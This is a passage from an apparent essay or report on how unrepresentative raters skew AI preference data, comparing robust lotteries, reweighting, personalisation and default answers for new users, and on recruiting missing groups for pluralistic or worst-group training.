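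A robust lottery helps when a group is under-represented but present. It requires only a limit, ρ, on how wrong the group's recorded share might be, whereas reweighting requires the group's true share of the population. Khalaf and colleagues' formula for choosing ρ allows for random error and gives about 0.02 for their Arena data at 95% confidence. Self-selection can require a much larger ρ, such as 0.7 in the earlier example, where enthusiasts made up 10% of the public and 80% of the raters.

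Like reweighting, the lottery assumes that the people who voted are typical of their group, and increasing ρ can't help if they aren't. People who wrote in languages other than the four largest had no influence on the Arena result at any value of ρ.

Personalisation serves the most active raters best. Maerten and colleagues' model was more accurate for the people in its training data, from whom it had far more ratings than the 15 it got from each new person. The blending method also limits new people, because it builds their taste mainly from those of existing raters. If no existing rater likes hand-drawn pictures, the blend may not represent that taste well, however carefully the new person rates. Many evaluations leave out the people with the least data, who are the hardest to personalise for. Guo and colleagues, for example, dropped everyone with fewer than three recorded interactions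 before testing their recommendations.

Someone who has never rated anything gets a default answer. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, the default is the answer that suits the average Arena voter, so any bias in who votes on Arena also affects the answers new users get. Ten comparisons by a user close 29% of the gap between that default and answers chosen with full knowledge of the user's tastes, and 40 close 58%.

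Most people would take a very long time to give that many ratings. At the rate of the Google developers whom Nam and colleagues studied, an average user would need about three years to give ten. A company could ask new users to compare some answers at sign-up, but those who skipped the questions would still get the default. The default therefore needs data from a representative sample of users, even if everything else is personalized.

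A taste that a developer chooses deliberately doesn't favour active raters in this way, at least until the developer starts collecting feedback. The ratings will then come from people who chose the product partly for its look. They are likely to approve of that look, so their approval would be weak evidence of what other people want.

People can also state their tastes without any history of ratings, by adding an instruction or a reference picture. This works only if they know what they want and can express it, and if the model can still produce it.

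A developer has to recruit people from groups that are missing from the data. Pluralistic methods can make good use of a small sample. If 300 recruits who don't use image generators join 30,000 volunteers, they supply about 1% of an ordinary average and barely change it. Under worst-group training, they could change the result completely, but their random errors would have the same influence. The smallest ethnic group in the HUMAINE test supplied 1,392 votes, which is only about 13 for each pair of the 15 models.
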